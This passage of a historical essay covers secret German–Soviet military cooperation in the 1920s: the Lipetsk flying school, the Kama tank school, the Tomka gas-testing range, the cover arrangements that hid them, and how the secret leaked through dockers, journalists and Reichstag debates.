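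Lieth-Thomsen, the head of the Moscow Centre, signed the formal agreement for the Germans on 15 April 1925, and Pyotr Baranov, the commander of the Soviet air force, signed for the Soviets. The agreement let the Germans train their airmen, fly where they liked and test prototypes. In return they had to share technical knowledge, keep in direct contact with Soviet air force institutions, train Soviet officers and mechanics, and let Soviet pilots fly the German prototypes. The first six Germans arrived soon after the fighter planes. They included Walter Stahr, a retired major who had led fighter units on the Western Front and who ran the school for five years.

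The Germans had to build nearly everything. The Soviets supplied stone and timber. According to Speidel, everything else came from Germany, down to the last nail. Junge reports that the defence ministry first set aside 600,000 roubles, two-thirds for living quarters, washrooms and kitchens, and spent another 560,000 on buildings in April and May 1927 alone. Together these sums come to about 2.5 million marks at the fixed exchange rate. By 1928 the site had five large hangars, a workshop, two engine test bays, a telephone exchange, radio, a hospital, a library, an officers' mess and a bunker-like building for testing weapons.

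The school was expensive to run. Junge puts the cost at nearly 4 million marks in 1929, so Speidel's figure of 2 million a year can at best be an average.

The Germans used two covers. On the Soviet side, the base passed as the "4th squadron" of a Soviet air unit. Speidel says that a few obsolete reconnaissance aircraft stood on the field to represent it, but Junge writes that the airfield really belonged to a 4th squadron. On the German side, the base went by the name of a scientific institute for testing aircraft, *Wivupal* for short. Staff wore civilian clothes or Soviet uniforms without badges of rank. Soviet militia guarded the perimeter against outsiders, while the Germans could come and go.

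The Germans had first hoped to disguise their flying better by using the Ju-22, a fighter from the Junkers plant at Fili that the Soviets had chosen as a standard type, so that nobody could tell German flights from Soviet ones. They gave up the idea after a test pilot found that correcting with the rudder at high speed threw the aircraft into a dangerous spin.

Speidel counts about 60 Germans who stayed all year, some 50 more on the summer courses and between 70 and 100 in the testing group, for a summer total of about 200. After 1930, when testing became the main work, the summer total rose to about 300. Junge gives much the same numbers, with the peak in 1931. Johnson estimates that nearly 1,000 Germans lived at Lipetsk over the whole period. Speidel mentions the Russians there only as "a fairly large number" of civilian workers, but Junge reports at least 267 Russians in the staff section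 alone, alongside 35 Germans. Hundreds of people at Lipetsk therefore knew that the 4th squadron was German. The secret held as well as it did because the Soviet state controlled who could get near the town and who could leave the country.

### What stayed in Germany

Many of the civilian flying schools that prepared men for Lipetsk at first belonged to Sportflug, a company the army had helped set up, which had ten schools around the country. The 1926 air agreement banned the state from financing such schools, so the army had to restructure the arrangement, but it kept paying for training there from the secret budget.

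Three groups of men passed through these schools. The first two were serving officers, many of whom had flown in the war, and civilian flying staff. The third, which became the most important, had the code name *Jungmärker*. These were young men, usually straight out of secondary school, who had applied to become officers. They learned to fly before they enlisted, which let the army get round the 1926 limit on military pilot's licences because they were officially still civilians.

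All three groups trained together up to the B 2, an advanced civil licence. The number of people flying rose every year, and Speidel admits that this made the schools steadily harder to pass off as civilian.

From 1927 the airline pilots' school at Schleissheim, near Munich, kept back about 30 pupils a year for military work, and the best ten went on to Lipetsk to learn air combat.

Observers trained differently. An observer sat behind the pilot of a reconnaissance aircraft, where he navigated, took photographs, operated the radio and directed artillery fire. From 1928, trainees spent the winter half-year in Berlin studying air tactics and radio, and the summer half-year in Russia. To avoid using an aircraft when teaching artillery spotting, instructors in Germany put the "aircraft" radio on a mountain more than 1,000 metres high, with the guns and the target on the plain below.

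The army also divided the testing of new aircraft between Germany and Russia. The defence ministry had staff preparing test centres from 1920, according to *Erprobungsstellen der Luftwaffe (Bestand)*, the German Federal Archives' guide to its files on them. Companies designed and built the aircraft in Germany and flew them first at their own airfields. The army then tested them at Rechlin, a secret airfield on a lake north of Berlin. An unarmed aircraft could pass for a mail plane or a fast courier, but once engineers had fitted guns and bomb racks, its next flight had to be in Russia.

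The same rule applied to each piece of equipment. Speidel's best example is the aerial camera, which the army tested fully at home because Germany could make cameras legally and they had civilian demand and an export market. Bombs, machine guns, bombsights and the reflector sights that fighter pilots aimed with had no civilian use, so anyone who saw one in an aircraft would have known what it was for.

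By 1931 the limits at home had eased enough for the Germans to move observer training from Lipetsk to Braunschweig, where the airline pilots' school already served as cover.

### Fighter pilots and observers

The school opened without a syllabus. Its instructors had wartime experience and manuals from 1918, but foreign air forces had advanced since then. In 1925 Stahr's staff formed a training squadron from the permanent civilian pilots. In winter the squadron tested formations and methods of attack, fitting skis to the aircraft when there was snow, and in summer it taught what had worked.

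In the summer courses, pilots flew alone at first, then in a section of three, and then in a squadron of nine. The largest air battle the school could stage was between two squadrons. The first courses, from 1925 to 1927, were refreshers for men who had been fighter pilots in the war. The school began training Reichswehr officers as new fighter pilots in 1926, and the Jungmärker in 1928. The Jungmärker did better than the officers, as the instructors had expected of younger men, and from then on only they took the fighter course.

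The Fokker D.XIII was one of the fastest fighters in the world in 1925, but the school never got a replacement because Germany had neither the factories nor the money to build new types for training. Mechanics stripped the worst aircraft for parts to keep others flying. The pilots also lacked oxygen equipment, and the ageing Fokkers climbed badly, so the school could not properly teach high-altitude combat and turned to low-level attacks. At the end of the 1920s mechanics fitted the fighters with bomb racks, creating the first *Jabo*, or fighter-bomber. Speidel admits that the shortage of equipment was partly responsible for this change, but adds that the pilots saw its tactical value early.

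Speidel estimates that the school had trained about 120 fighter pilots by 1933. Junge divides these into 30 pilots from the war, 20 civilians and, by subtraction, about 70 newcomers. The last figure is plausible because the school took newcomers for eight summers and aimed for ten a year. Speidel calls all 120 excellently trained, but elsewhere concedes that a few did not meet the standard. The school passed them anyway because the rearmament plan had already counted on them.

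About 100 observers trained at Lipetsk from 1928 to 1930. Junge gives 30 places on each course, or 90 over the three years, but also a target of at least 13 fully trained observers a year, or only about 40 in all. The figure of 100 probably counts everyone who took the course, and the number fit for war at the end of it may have been much lower. Speidel complains that there were too many observers for the aircraft in working order. The course ended with several weeks on a Soviet training ground near Voronezh, where the observers directed the fire of real Soviet batteries, which they could not do anywhere in Germany.

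Speidel writes that losses were low, given how hard the pilots flew. Junge counts three fatal crashes.

### Testing warplanes

From 1928 the testing group grew into the largest part of the school. Officers of the Weapons Office led the group, with engineers from Rechlin and the aircraft companies. Johnson reports that all seven German aircraft makers secretly sent prototypes to Lipetsk.

The group tested only designs that seemed ready for factory production. The army then chose not to produce them, because aircraft went out of date within a few years and a stock would have been expensive and hard to hide. Instead, the engineers prepared drawings and production plans and stored them. After the trials of 1931, the army stopped waiting for something better and adopted that year's models as standard. These were two types each of fighter, short-range reconnaissance aircraft and long-range reconnaissance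 aircraft. The long-range aircraft could also serve as light bombers.

Junge credits Lipetsk with the Heinkel He 45 and He 46 reconnaissance aircraft and the Dornier Do 11, a bomber that the army picked for production from 1932 although it flew badly. Any foreign government that counted German warplanes in 1931 would have found almost none, even though six designs were ready for the factories.

### Moving people and freight

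Before an officer left for a long stay at Lipetsk, the ministry discharged him from the army, with his consent, and struck his name from the official list of officers. He could not tell even his closest relatives why he had resigned or what his new job was, and the ministry worked out a separate cover story for each man. It promised to take him back on his return, but he had no legal claim to this. If the secret had come out in the meantime, he might well have remained a civilian permanently.

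He travelled on a real passport with valid transit visas, in which only the name and occupation were false. The government sending him had issued the passport, so he avoided the risk that a forgery might fail at a border. The ministry also had to approve his clothes, because it worried that officers buying civilian suits would all choose the same one. The men went in small groups on the Paris to Riga express. At Daugavpils in Latvia (then Dünaburg to the Germans), Soviet travel agents quietly took charge of them. Speidel names the agency as Intourist, which Moscow founded only in 1929, so this part of his account must describe the later years. The Soviet border guards knew the men were coming and treated them politely. Speidel noticed that they treated ordinary foreigners very differently, and an observant fellow passenger could have noticed it too.

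Some men came home by the same route and others on Soviet ships from Leningrad. The ships avoided Latvia and Lithuania but ended at a German port, where the customs officers knew nothing of the secret. To avoid them, some passengers slipped ashore at night along the Kiel Canal.

Freight was harder to hide than people. The army could not send it through Poland, which was an enemy. The only usable railway ran through Lithuania and Latvia, with six border and customs checks, so the army sent by rail only what could pass as ordinary trade. It flew new aircraft to Lipetsk nonstop at high altitude. When the Gulf of Finland was clear of ice, nearly everything else went by sea to Leningrad from the free port of Stettin, where goods in transit were exempt from customs duty.

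Bombs and ammunition were too dangerous and too obvious to ship through Stettin, so officers loaded them onto small sailing boats at quieter places and took them across the Baltic without papers. Some of these boats were lost with everything on board. When pilots died at Lipetsk, their comrades packed the coffins in crates, declared them as machine parts, and brought them out of the free port at Stettin with the help of a few customs officials who knew the secret.

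The school's Fokkers had Napier engines from Britain, one of the powers that had banned Germany from having such aircraft. The German army shipped engines that needed major repairs from Russia to the manufacturer in England and collected them afterwards. Speidel says that the disguise worked, but he does not say whose engines the British thought they were repairing. The simplest explanation is that they took them for Soviet property, since the Soviet Union was free to own British engines.

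The staff in Berlin used two front companies to deal with shippers and officials. Speidel neither names nor dates them. He joined the work in 1927, when the army was closing down WIKO, so he may be describing successors or repeating what he had heard about the earlier companies.

The Moscow Centre occupied a plain building in a once-fashionable street, next door to a foreign diplomatic mission. Speidel writes that its work there was noticed over the ten years, but nobody disturbed it. The Centre handled the money, bought supplies that the Soviet planned economy rationed, looked after German travellers from the day they reached Moscow until they left, and ran a courier service to the bases. Private and official letters between the bases and Germany travelled in the foreign ministry's diplomatic bags, which customs officers could not open. The Centre did not command the bases. Lipetsk took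 its orders from the air inspectorate in Berlin, but depended on the Centre for everything that had to come from the Soviet authorities.

### What the Soviets controlled

Inside the fence, the Germans ran the school themselves, and they could fly more freely than they could have in Germany. They could fly anywhere except in small closed zones over industrial plants. According to Speidel, the Soviets did not control the route, destination or purpose of any flight.

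On the ground, the Soviets controlled nearly everything else. A Soviet liaison officer supervised all contact with the outside world except the German courier to Moscow. He also arranged the food, and the colony never ran short, even when people nearby were starving. The secret police watched the staff. At another base that Speidel does not name, the Germans lived more or less behind barbed wire. Speidel knew that the Soviet air force could have imposed the same conditions at Lipetsk at any time.

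The Soviet soldiers who serviced the aircraft watched the Germans most closely. They were also the pupils on the technical courses that the Germans had agreed to give, so the school could not do without them or keep them away from the aircraft. They could have stopped all flying at any time. Speidel found them keen, capable and modest, and had no doubt that they were reporting on him.

In the exercises near Voronezh, German aircraft increasingly arrived at the agreed place and time to find no Soviet troops, or circled over a target while the Soviet battery did not answer the radio. Each time the Soviets apologised politely and blamed a misunderstanding, and Speidel could never prove that they did it on purpose. Junge adds that by the early 1930s a growing number of German goods were damaged on arrival or in storage, apparently deliberately.

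## The Kama tank school and the Tomka gas-testing site

The Reichswehr secured a site for its tank school at Kazan, a city on the Volga some 700 kilometres east of Moscow, more than two years before it had any tanks to drive there. At Lipetsk, by contrast, it had fighters before it had an airfield. A gas-testing range farther down the Volga, which needed much less equipment, began operating before the tank school did.

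Both bases were small. The Soviet share of the blue budget was around 6.5 million marks in 1929, and subtracting Junge's figure for Lipetsk leaves perhaps 2.5 million for the tank school, the gas range and the Moscow Centre together. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different historians who may not have counted the same things. Few Germans can have worked outside Lipetsk, since Military History Now puts the total who took part in the training at fewer than a thousand, and Johnson counts nearly that many at Lipetsk alone.

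### A tank school without tanks

The contract that WIKO signed on 9 December 1926 gave the Germans the old Kargopol barracks at Kazan. According to Fudalej's summary of the terms, the German side paid almost all the costs, while the Red Army only had to support its own trainees and pay for the fuel and ammunition they used. The Germans meant to improve their tanks there, work out how to use them in battle, and train instructors for the tank force they hoped to have.

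Accounts of when the school opened differ by several years. The two sides planned to open it in 1927, but Fudalej says it opened in 1929 and blames the delay on international complications and a lack of training equipment. The complications must have included the scandal over the Russian shells. Equipment was short because Germany had given up its tanks after the war and the Soviets had few to lend. Govan (1979), in *The Tank Builders*, a history of Soviet tank design based almost entirely on Soviet sources, counts 144 tanks in the whole Red Army in 1927, most of them foreign-made.

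The other evidence fits a 1929 start. In May of that year, the German foreign ministry was still discussing how to get the tanks to Russia, and the first course on Fudalej's list is for 1929 and 1930. Brewminate, a history website, dates the start of building work to 1927 and says the school was fully operational once the prototypes arrived in 1929. Speidel's later date is one of his slips about branches other than his own.

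The same Brewminate article says that German firms sent teams of engineers to live at Kama from 1926. That is too early, because the contract dates from the last weeks of that year and construction came later. More likely, 1926 was when the firms began designing the tanks in Germany.

### The "large tractors"

Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler each built two tanks under the name *Grosstraktor*, or "large tractor". Each tank weighed about 16 tonnes, carried a crew of six and had a 75-millimetre gun and three machine guns. The hulls were mild steel rather than armour plate, so the tanks were unfit for combat but good enough to test whether the engine, steering and gun worked together.

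The firms finished designing and building the tanks by 1928. The Control Commission had already left, so no Allied inspectors could enter the workshops. The army still did not want to drive and fire the tanks at home because, like armed aircraft, they were hard to disguise. A heavy tracked chassis might pass for farm or building machinery, but a turret with a 75-millimetre gun could not.

Germany shipped the six tanks east in 1929 disguised as tractors for Krupp's farming concession. It was a good cover because Krupp did have the land and did make tractors. Fudalej found that the Germans also considered sending ordinary Krupp tractors, which they could have declared truthfully, and rebuilding them as tanks on site, most probably at Kazan.

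Carl von Schubert, the foreign ministry's senior official, wrote notes about the tank shipment on 27 February, 16 April and 12 May 1929, and an army captain named Hoffmeister wrote another on 1 March. Schubert's note of 12 May records that Krupp's contract for the tanks had already been signed in Moscow and that the tanks should leave as soon as possible. The foreign ministry therefore knew that the "tractors" were tanks. This supports Rothfels's view that the government covered the army's Russian policy, at least by the end of the 1920s.

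In 1930 Krupp and Rheinmetall built four lighter tanks, again calling them "tractors" (*Leichttraktor*, "light tractor"). They weighed just under 9 tonnes and had 37-millimetre guns. They also went to Kazan, bringing the school's German tanks to ten. None of the designs went into mass production. They served to teach the firms how to build tanks, since German industry had made very few during the war and none for a decade after it. By the autumn of 1932 the army was considering bringing one of the tanks back for trials at Kummersdorf, its proving ground south of Berlin.

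After the Second World War, Walther Nehring, a retired tank general, claimed in his history of the German tank force that the work with the Soviets had not violated the Treaty of Versailles. Fudalej calls this plainly untrue, because the treaty forbade Germany to make tanks and its army to have them. The loophole in Article 171 for work done abroad did not cover these tanks, because the firms built them in Germany and so broke the treaty before shipping them.

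### Twenty-one graduates

Only 21 German officers completed the tank course at Kama, according to Zeidler's lists, cited by Fudalej, and none ranked above captain. The courses lasted two years, with 10 officers in 1929–30 and 11 in 1931–32. Another 10 started in 1933, but the school closed before they could finish. These numbers are much smaller than those implied by popular accounts, which often describe Kama as the place where the German tank force trained.

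The trainees also did not learn to command large formations, though some books claim they did. The German inspector who visited in the autumn of 1930 reported mainly on exercises by platoons, which are groups of a few tanks. Fudalej finds no clear evidence in the surviving documents of training at battalion level. The site had ten German tanks, and fewer than that worked on most days, so it is hard to see how such training could have happened. But the army wanted instructors, and an instructor who had driven, fired and repaired a tank could teach others once Germany had more tanks.

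The Soviets got far more places than the Germans. They sent a new group each year, with 10 officers in 1929, then 30, 40 and 100. In 1932 the school, which Germany paid for, had about nine Soviet trainees for every German. Some of the Soviets may have been closer to observers than full students, since their groups stayed a year at most and the Germans stayed two.

The Red Army had good reason to send more people each year because its tank factories were growing quickly. According to Govan, by the end of 1931 they had built about 960 T-18s, the first series-produced Soviet tank, and had three newer models in production. Those models were based on British and American tanks the Soviets had bought, not on the German ones at Kazan. German reports from 1929 to 1931 mention no Soviet tanks of German design. By then the Soviets probably valued the lessons at Kama more than the machines. In 1933,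 with relations cooling, they sent only three or four men.

In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, Johnson says that the cooperation as a whole helped the Soviets train "thousands of their own officers". Kama accounts for fewer than 200 of them. The rest would have to come from Lipetsk, where the Soviets trained only small groups, and from exchanges and staff courses in Germany. The figure looks high unless he is also counting men whom the graduates later taught.

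### Guderian inspected Kama but did not train there

Heinz Guderian, who led German tank forces in Poland, France and Russia, is the best-known person linked to Kama. He visited the school as an inspector, at least twice according to Fudalej, though many books wrongly say he trained there. Realnoe Vremya's *Main Wehrmacht's tank became bogged down near Kazan* reports that he came with an inspection commission in 1932. He was then chief of staff to General Oswald Lutz, who had been in charge of the school from Berlin since 1931, so inspecting it was part of his job. He was also too senior to be a pupil, because he had been a major since 1927 and the courses took nobody above captain.

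The mistake is easy to make because writers tend to list everyone who went to the Soviet Union together. Military History Now says that more than 40 future generals "visited, studied, trained, or taught" there. It names Guderian and Wilhelm Keitel among several future marshals, though Guderian never became one. Keitel did visit, but a reader will naturally assume he studied there. Fudalej lists several historians who went further and wrote that Guderian, or the later war minister Werner von Blomberg, trained in Russia. He finds the same error in Johnson's 2012 master's thesis on Kama, and he harshly criticizes how much the thesis took over from older books. Johnson's later work rests on archives in both countries, so this criticism should not count against all of it.

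Guderian did nothing to correct the story. He left Kama out of his memoirs and out of a questionnaire, probably one he filled in for the Americans after his capture. The questionnaire is described in a 1955 letter to Nehring from General Josef Harpe, who had served at the school. Harpe thought it best to publish no names, since most of the men involved objected. With the participants silent and most of the files burned, Guderian's famous name became linked to the school and remained so.

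### Gas trials on the Volga

Chemists could study poison gas in a German laboratory without attracting attention, but they needed outdoor trials to learn how wind, temperature and ground affected it and how well an aircraft could deliver it. Those trials would release gas over a wide area, which could endanger anyone living downwind, and they required equipment that Germany was not allowed to have. Until early 1927, Allied officers might also have turned up at a test in Germany.

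Germany had suitable land for gas testing, but in the 1920s the army could not use it without the neighbours, the newspapers and foreign governments finding out. In 1934, when secrecy mattered less, the army set up its own gas range at Raubkammer, on a heath in northern Germany.

The first trials in Russia took place in 1926 at Podosinki, near Moscow, where the Germans tested aircraft as carriers for chemical weapons. They used Gela, the front company with the agricultural name, as cover. Farmers and foresters had recently begun to treat crops and woods from the air, so such a firm had an innocent reason to load chemicals into an aeroplane. The German team finished its report on 21 December 1926, and the army gave up Podosinki in 1927.

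Trials resumed in 1928 at a range near Volsk, about 100 kilometres north of Saratov on the lower Volga. The Germans called it Tomka, a name the army had made up. Speidel notes that no such place existed, so nobody who saw the name in a letter could have found it on a map. He dates the base to "about 1927/28" and calls it a school for gas warfare. Fudalej treats it as a research site, which is more convincing, because he gives trainee numbers for the tank and flying schools but mentions no courses at Tomka.

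One aim, as Johnson has described, was to test a new equivalent of mustard gas. Mustard gas, which Germany first used in 1917, is an oily liquid that blisters skin and lungs and can make ground dangerous for days. Testing such a weapon requires a range large enough to spread it, and people must then stay off the ground until it is safe again.

Tomka was more of a joint undertaking than Lipetsk. Fishman, the Soviet chemical weapons chief, shared control with two German chemists, Ludwig von Sicherer and Alexander von Grundherr. The Soviets therefore saw the results as they came in, without waiting for a German report.

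The Germans tested gas at Tomka only until 1931, although they kept the base for another two years. Accounts that date Tomka from 1926 to 1933 include both the Podosinki trials and these idle years. Podosinki probably also explains why Speidel and Fudalej count three bases, while Johnson counts four in War on the Rocks.

After the Germans left, the Red Army kept the range and expanded it into its most important chemical weapons site. The town that grew up beside it, Shikhany, dates its founding to 1928.

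### Heavy crates and empty land

Nearly everything Kama needed as a tank school had to come from Germany through a port. The tanks were too big to hide among other goods, so the army needed a false description that would satisfy people who could see their size. Each tank also added to the number of Germans who knew the secret, including workmen at three large firms, foreign ministry officials and a few customs officers. Once the tanks were at Kazan, the school could not easily move.

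The gas range mainly needed a large area of thinly populated land and a police force to keep people off it, and the Soviet Union already had both. Chemists and their instruments could travel as ordinary passengers and freight. The Germans could abandon an inconvenient site and start again elsewhere, as they did within about a year of giving up Podosinki. The most likely witnesses were local people who saw or smelled something, and they had no free press to tell and little chance of leaving the country.

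The army seems to have seen the difference too. In August 1930, when the Weapons Office was considering how to end or reduce the work in Russia, an internal paper proposed cutting what was probably the aviation work first, then gas, and tanks last.

Polish intelligence learned more about tanks than about any other part of the cooperation, but it learned this from an informant, not by noticing the shipments. The informant worked in the motor transport inspectorate in Berlin, which ran the tank school at Kama. Speidel writes that the artillery inspectorate, in the same ministry, ran Tomka. An informant there could have exposed the gas range just as easily, no matter how little had been shipped across the border.

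Even with a source in the right office, the Poles made basic mistakes, some of which came from the code names. "Kama" combined the first letters of Kazan and of Malbrandt, the lieutenant colonel who chose the site. The ministry also used "Katorg", short for "Kazan technical organisation", and the Soviets called it TEKO. Polish intelligence took Kama and Katorg for two separate bases. A 1931 Polish analysis was almost exactly right about the school's structure and staff but placed it near Izhevsk, nearly 400 kilometres from Kazan according to Fudalej. Kama is also a large river in that region, which probably explains the error. Some Polish historians were still giving the wrong town in the 2010s.

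## What the Allied inspectors could see, and how the secret leaked

Speidel wrote in 1953 that the disguise had held to the end on both sides of the border, but his editor, Rothfels, had printed evidence against this a few pages earlier. In December 1926 a former head of the German government told the Reichstag about Sondergruppe R, GEFU, WIKO and the Junkers contract. Rothfels compared the speech with what historians knew by the 1950s and found a good deal of it right or half right. Dockers, journalists and members of parliament exposed most of the secret, and the Allied inspectors seem to have contributed very little.

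### The Control Commission at work

According to the history website HistoryNet, more than 1,000 Control Commission officers and officials set up headquarters in Berlin in the summer of 1919 and sent teams across the country to close arms factories and look for hidden weapons. They can only have been preparing that summer, since the treaty did not take effect until January 1920. French generals led the Commission throughout. Its officers made thousands of visits and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and several million rifles, so they dealt with most of what the old imperial army had left behind.

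The inspectors rarely surprised anyone. German liaison officers travelled with them and had to know their destination beforehand, so the army had time to warn the barracks or factory. In late 1922 crowds attacked inspectors in the Bavarian towns of Passau and Ingolstadt. After French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr in January 1923, the German government stopped cooperating, and the Commission could do almost nothing for most of that year. The army founded GEFU and ordered its hundred Fokkers during those months.

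Melville wrote that the Commission counted it a great success to find a few thousand rifles or a dozen machine guns, while dealers were shipping far more abroad. He claimed that Germany sent about 900,000 rifles to Russia in 1921 alone, but he named no source, and the figure is probably much too high. But he also cited Anthony Fokker's memoirs, in which Fokker admits taking twenty trainloads of aircraft and parts from Germany to the Netherlands when they should have gone to the Allies. Inspectors searching German hangars could not have found those aircraft.

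The Commission failed to stop the work in Russia for three reasons. The treaty gave it no right to follow the work across the border, German officials obstructed it inside Germany, and by the end the Allied governments no longer wanted to act on what they learned.

The border protected the bases completely but the rest of the operation much less, because every project in Russia had an office, a bank account or a workshop in Germany. GEFU's office was at 11 Keithstrasse in Berlin, and its partner in the Volga gas works, the Stoltzenberg firm, had an office next door at number 9. Every week or two GEFU sent money to banks in Moscow, including 550,000 dollars in May 1925. The Commission could demand any document it thought necessary, including the records of these accounts, but there is no sign that it asked for them. In March 1926 rumours about the accounts spread in Berlin, and the army moved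 the balance into the name of one of its officers, Lieutenant Colonel Senftleben. That December a Social Democratic deputy read out some of GEFU's bank correspondence in the Prussian parliament.

The Commission left Germany on 31 January 1927. John Morgan, a British brigadier who had served on it, wrote in 1945 that its final report found that Germany had never disarmed, had never meant to and had spent seven years deceiving the inspectors. According to HistoryNet, the Commission instead declared Germany disarmed as the treaty required, in a report dated 1930, three years after it had left. The last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, which may explain the mix-up. The same article repeats the story of a secret annex to the Treaty of Rapallo, so it is not a careful guide to the documents. Morgan is easier to believe, although he had long argued that the Germans were fooling the Allies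 and may have chosen the report's harshest words.

### Dockers with a complaint about overtime

Dockers at Stettin were the first outsiders to notice the Russian shells. Late in September 1926, ships from Leningrad began unloading there and at Cavelwisch, just downriver. The men on the job worked far beyond the eight-hour day, slept on board for three weeks and earned 40 marks a day, when the normal rate was 7.50 to 9.75 marks, or at most 15 with overtime. Many other dockers were out of work. They were annoyed about the long hours and wanted to know what was going on.

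On 2 October their works council decided to look into it. The shipping agent said it was a government matter and he had to keep quiet. A council member who went to Cavelwisch saw uniformed soldiers on deck, keeping everyone off the ships. Someone had told the dockers doing the work that the cargo was scrap iron, but they thought the secrecy was ridiculous, so they had already broken some of the boxes on purpose and found artillery shells.

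The works council got no further because Communists led it. One of them talked openly around the port about the soldiers on deck but did not write about them in the party's newspaper. When the other dockers wanted to question five of the men who had unloaded the cargo, the chairman, also a Communist, made sure nobody invited them. The shells came from Soviet state factories, and the party did not want German workers to hear that Moscow was arming the Reichswehr.

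All this comes from *Sowjetgranaten* ("Soviet shells"), a pamphlet that the Social Democrats published in March 1927 and Melville translated. It was party propaganda against the Communists, but the main facts hold up. Franz Künstler, a Reichstag deputy, went to Stettin in January and interviewed two dockers. He worked out from the tonnage they gave him that at least 350,000 shells had arrived. The army had ordered between 300,000 and 400,000, a number he could not have known. The dockers also knew that the ships had come straight from Leningrad, because they had lived on board with the sailors for weeks.

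The army had paid the men well to keep them quiet, but the high pay helped make the other dockers suspicious. Disputes over money also threatened the secret elsewhere. Junkers wrote his memorandum because the army would not cover his losses. German workers came home from the Volga gas plant in 1926 with wages unpaid and threatened to sue, and GEFU's manager, a retired general, paid them to keep the case out of court. Several still talked to Künstler that winter. They told him they had been making phosgene and mustard gas, although the plant never went into production, and they mixed up the gases' wartime code names. But one had smuggled out his factory pass, and the Social Democrats printed a copy with his name removed.

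### The *Manchester Guardian* and Scheidemann's speech

The *Manchester Guardian*, which was not hostile to Germany, published the story on 2 December 1926 (Melville gives 3 December). It described five years of military cooperation between Germany and Russia, including the Junkers contract, the arms factories on Russian soil and the munitions ships at Stettin. Much of this was already known in Berlin. A columnist who signed himself Morus wrote in *Die Weltbühne* on 14 December that some German pacifists were dismissing the article with a superior smile. They said the main facts came from Junkers's memorandum, which every politically educated person had kept in his desk since the spring. Morus was appalled that they thought this a reason to do nothing.

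On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann took the story to the Reichstag. He had been the republic's first head of government and resigned in 1919 rather than sign the Treaty of Versailles, so nobody could plausibly accuse him of siding with the Allies. According to Rothfels, he was right or half right about the secret office in the defence ministry, the two front companies, the officers involved, the Junkers contract and how the army paid for it all. He was specific about three ships that had brought munitions from Leningrad, but Rothfels found him very vague about anything else the army was doing abroad.

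Most of what he could describe in detail was already over. GEFU had closed in the spring, the shells had arrived, and Junkers was about to hand Fili over to the Soviet state. But Lipetsk was still running and had just finished its second summer of training fighter pilots, and WIKO had signed the contract for the tank school at Kama only a week before he spoke. The failed ventures had left behind unpaid workers, creditors and a bitter manufacturer, who all had reasons to talk. The flying school had no such people, and its staff were officers who had risked their careers to be there and civilians the army had chosen with care.

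The debate that followed settled nothing. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx denied the story. Joseph Wirth, who had been chancellor at the time of Rapallo, defended the policy by pointing to the special conditions of 1920 to 1923. The Communist Wilhelm Koenen called the shells a nursery tale, and the Soviet foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, commented only "Made in England". Scheidemann attacked Moscow and the German Communists harder than he attacked the army, and ended by demanding that no more Soviet munitions go into German guns. The quarrel between the Social Democrats and the Communists drew attention away from most of his evidence.

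On 17 December the Reichstag voted Marx's government out. He returned in January with a cabinet further to the right, and Gessler was still his defence minister.

### Admissions

The denials gave way to partial admissions over the next ten weeks. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, printed nothing about the *Guardian*'s story until 16 December, when it called the story false but said some details looked genuine. It added that it did not claim to know the Soviet army's secrets. In January Nikolai Bukharin, a leader of the Soviet party, told a Moscow audience that there had been a contract with Junkers to build aircraft and that he saw nothing wrong with it. The German Communists admitted that the aircraft factory and the gas works existed, presenting them as Soviet defence projects, but continued to deny the shells.

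On 24 February 1927, less than four weeks after the last inspectors left Berlin, Gessler confirmed the Social Democrats' claims in a closed session of the Reichstag's foreign affairs committee. According to the *Rheinische Zeitung*, a Social Democratic newspaper, everyone in the lobbies knew within a few hours.

The Social Democrats wanted a parliamentary enquiry. The chancellor would agree to a full discussion only in absolute secrecy, and the discussion ended with Gessler promising to stop the munitions deals. The army seems to have stopped buying shells, and it closed WIKO. The scandal probably also helped to delay the tank school. Rothfels concluded that the debate changed the pace of the army's Russian policy but not its principle.

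The government acted much faster against people who exposed the secret. On 19 January 1927 the *Münchner Post*, a Social Democratic newspaper in Munich, named officers who had gone to Russia the year before to sign agreements. The public prosecutor immediately charged it with treason, and according to Melville this kept the rest of the republican press from pursuing the story. Carl Mertens, a pacifist who wrote about the secret army, moved to Geneva to escape the authorities.

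Some of what the critics said was badly wrong, which made it easier to dismiss them. Rudolf Breitscheid, a leading Social Democrat, told the foreign affairs committee that Germany had spent 250 million marks on arms production in Russia in the last quarter of 1926. That is nearly four times the army's entire annual secret budget at the end of the decade.

### A film company and a magazine

The next scandal came from the navy. Captain Walter Lohmann managed its secret money, some of it from the same Ruhr fund that had paid for the Fokkers, and used it for work on submarines, fast motorboats and naval aviation. He also invested it in private businesses that he hoped would earn a profit or provide cover. One of them, the film company Phoebus, lost a great deal of money. In August 1927 Kurt Wenkel, a business journalist, reported in the *Berliner Tageblatt* that the navy was funding the company.

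Wenkel had found the fund by following a failing company's debts. He was right that the navy was paying, but his story about films revealed little about the submarines. The government treated the affair as one officer's reckless speculation. Lohmann lost his post, Gessler resigned in January 1928, and General Wilhelm Groener replaced him as defence minister. Groener accepted the secret rearmament and wanted better control of its money. Some of the finance and audit officials on Rothfels's list of people who knew the secret may have first heard of it then. If so, the exposure made the hidden budget more orderly and probably more secure.

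Melville says that Captain Lohmann went to Russia in 1922 to study the northern ports. He also links Lohmann to submarine building in Spain, which he places at Vigo, although the boat in question was built at Cádiz. He then describes the German and Soviet fleets holding joint exercises in the Baltic every year, which is hard to believe because the German navy's leaders had kept away from the Soviets for fear of another mutiny.

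On 12 March 1929, *Die Weltbühne*, a small left-wing Berlin weekly that Carl von Ossietzky had edited since 1927, published an article on German aviation by Walter Kreiser, who used a false name. Kreiser drew on his knowledge of the industry and the published minutes of a Reichstag committee. He described a disguised military flying section at an airfield just outside Berlin, and ended by remarking that not all of its aircraft were always in Germany. Readers who remembered the 1926 revelations could guess that the others were in the Soviet Union. The army was in fact sending its best prototypes to Lipetsk for weapons trials.

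The authorities took more than two years to bring the case to trial. In November 1931 the supreme court in Leipzig heard it behind closed doors and sentenced both men to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. A false story would not have betrayed any secrets, so the verdict in effect confirmed the report, as any foreign embassy in Berlin could conclude. No government took the matter up. Kreiser fled abroad. Ossietzky stayed and went to prison in May 1932, was released in an amnesty that December, and was arrested again by the new Nazi government in February 1933. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 while still in custody and died in 1938.

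### Reading the army list

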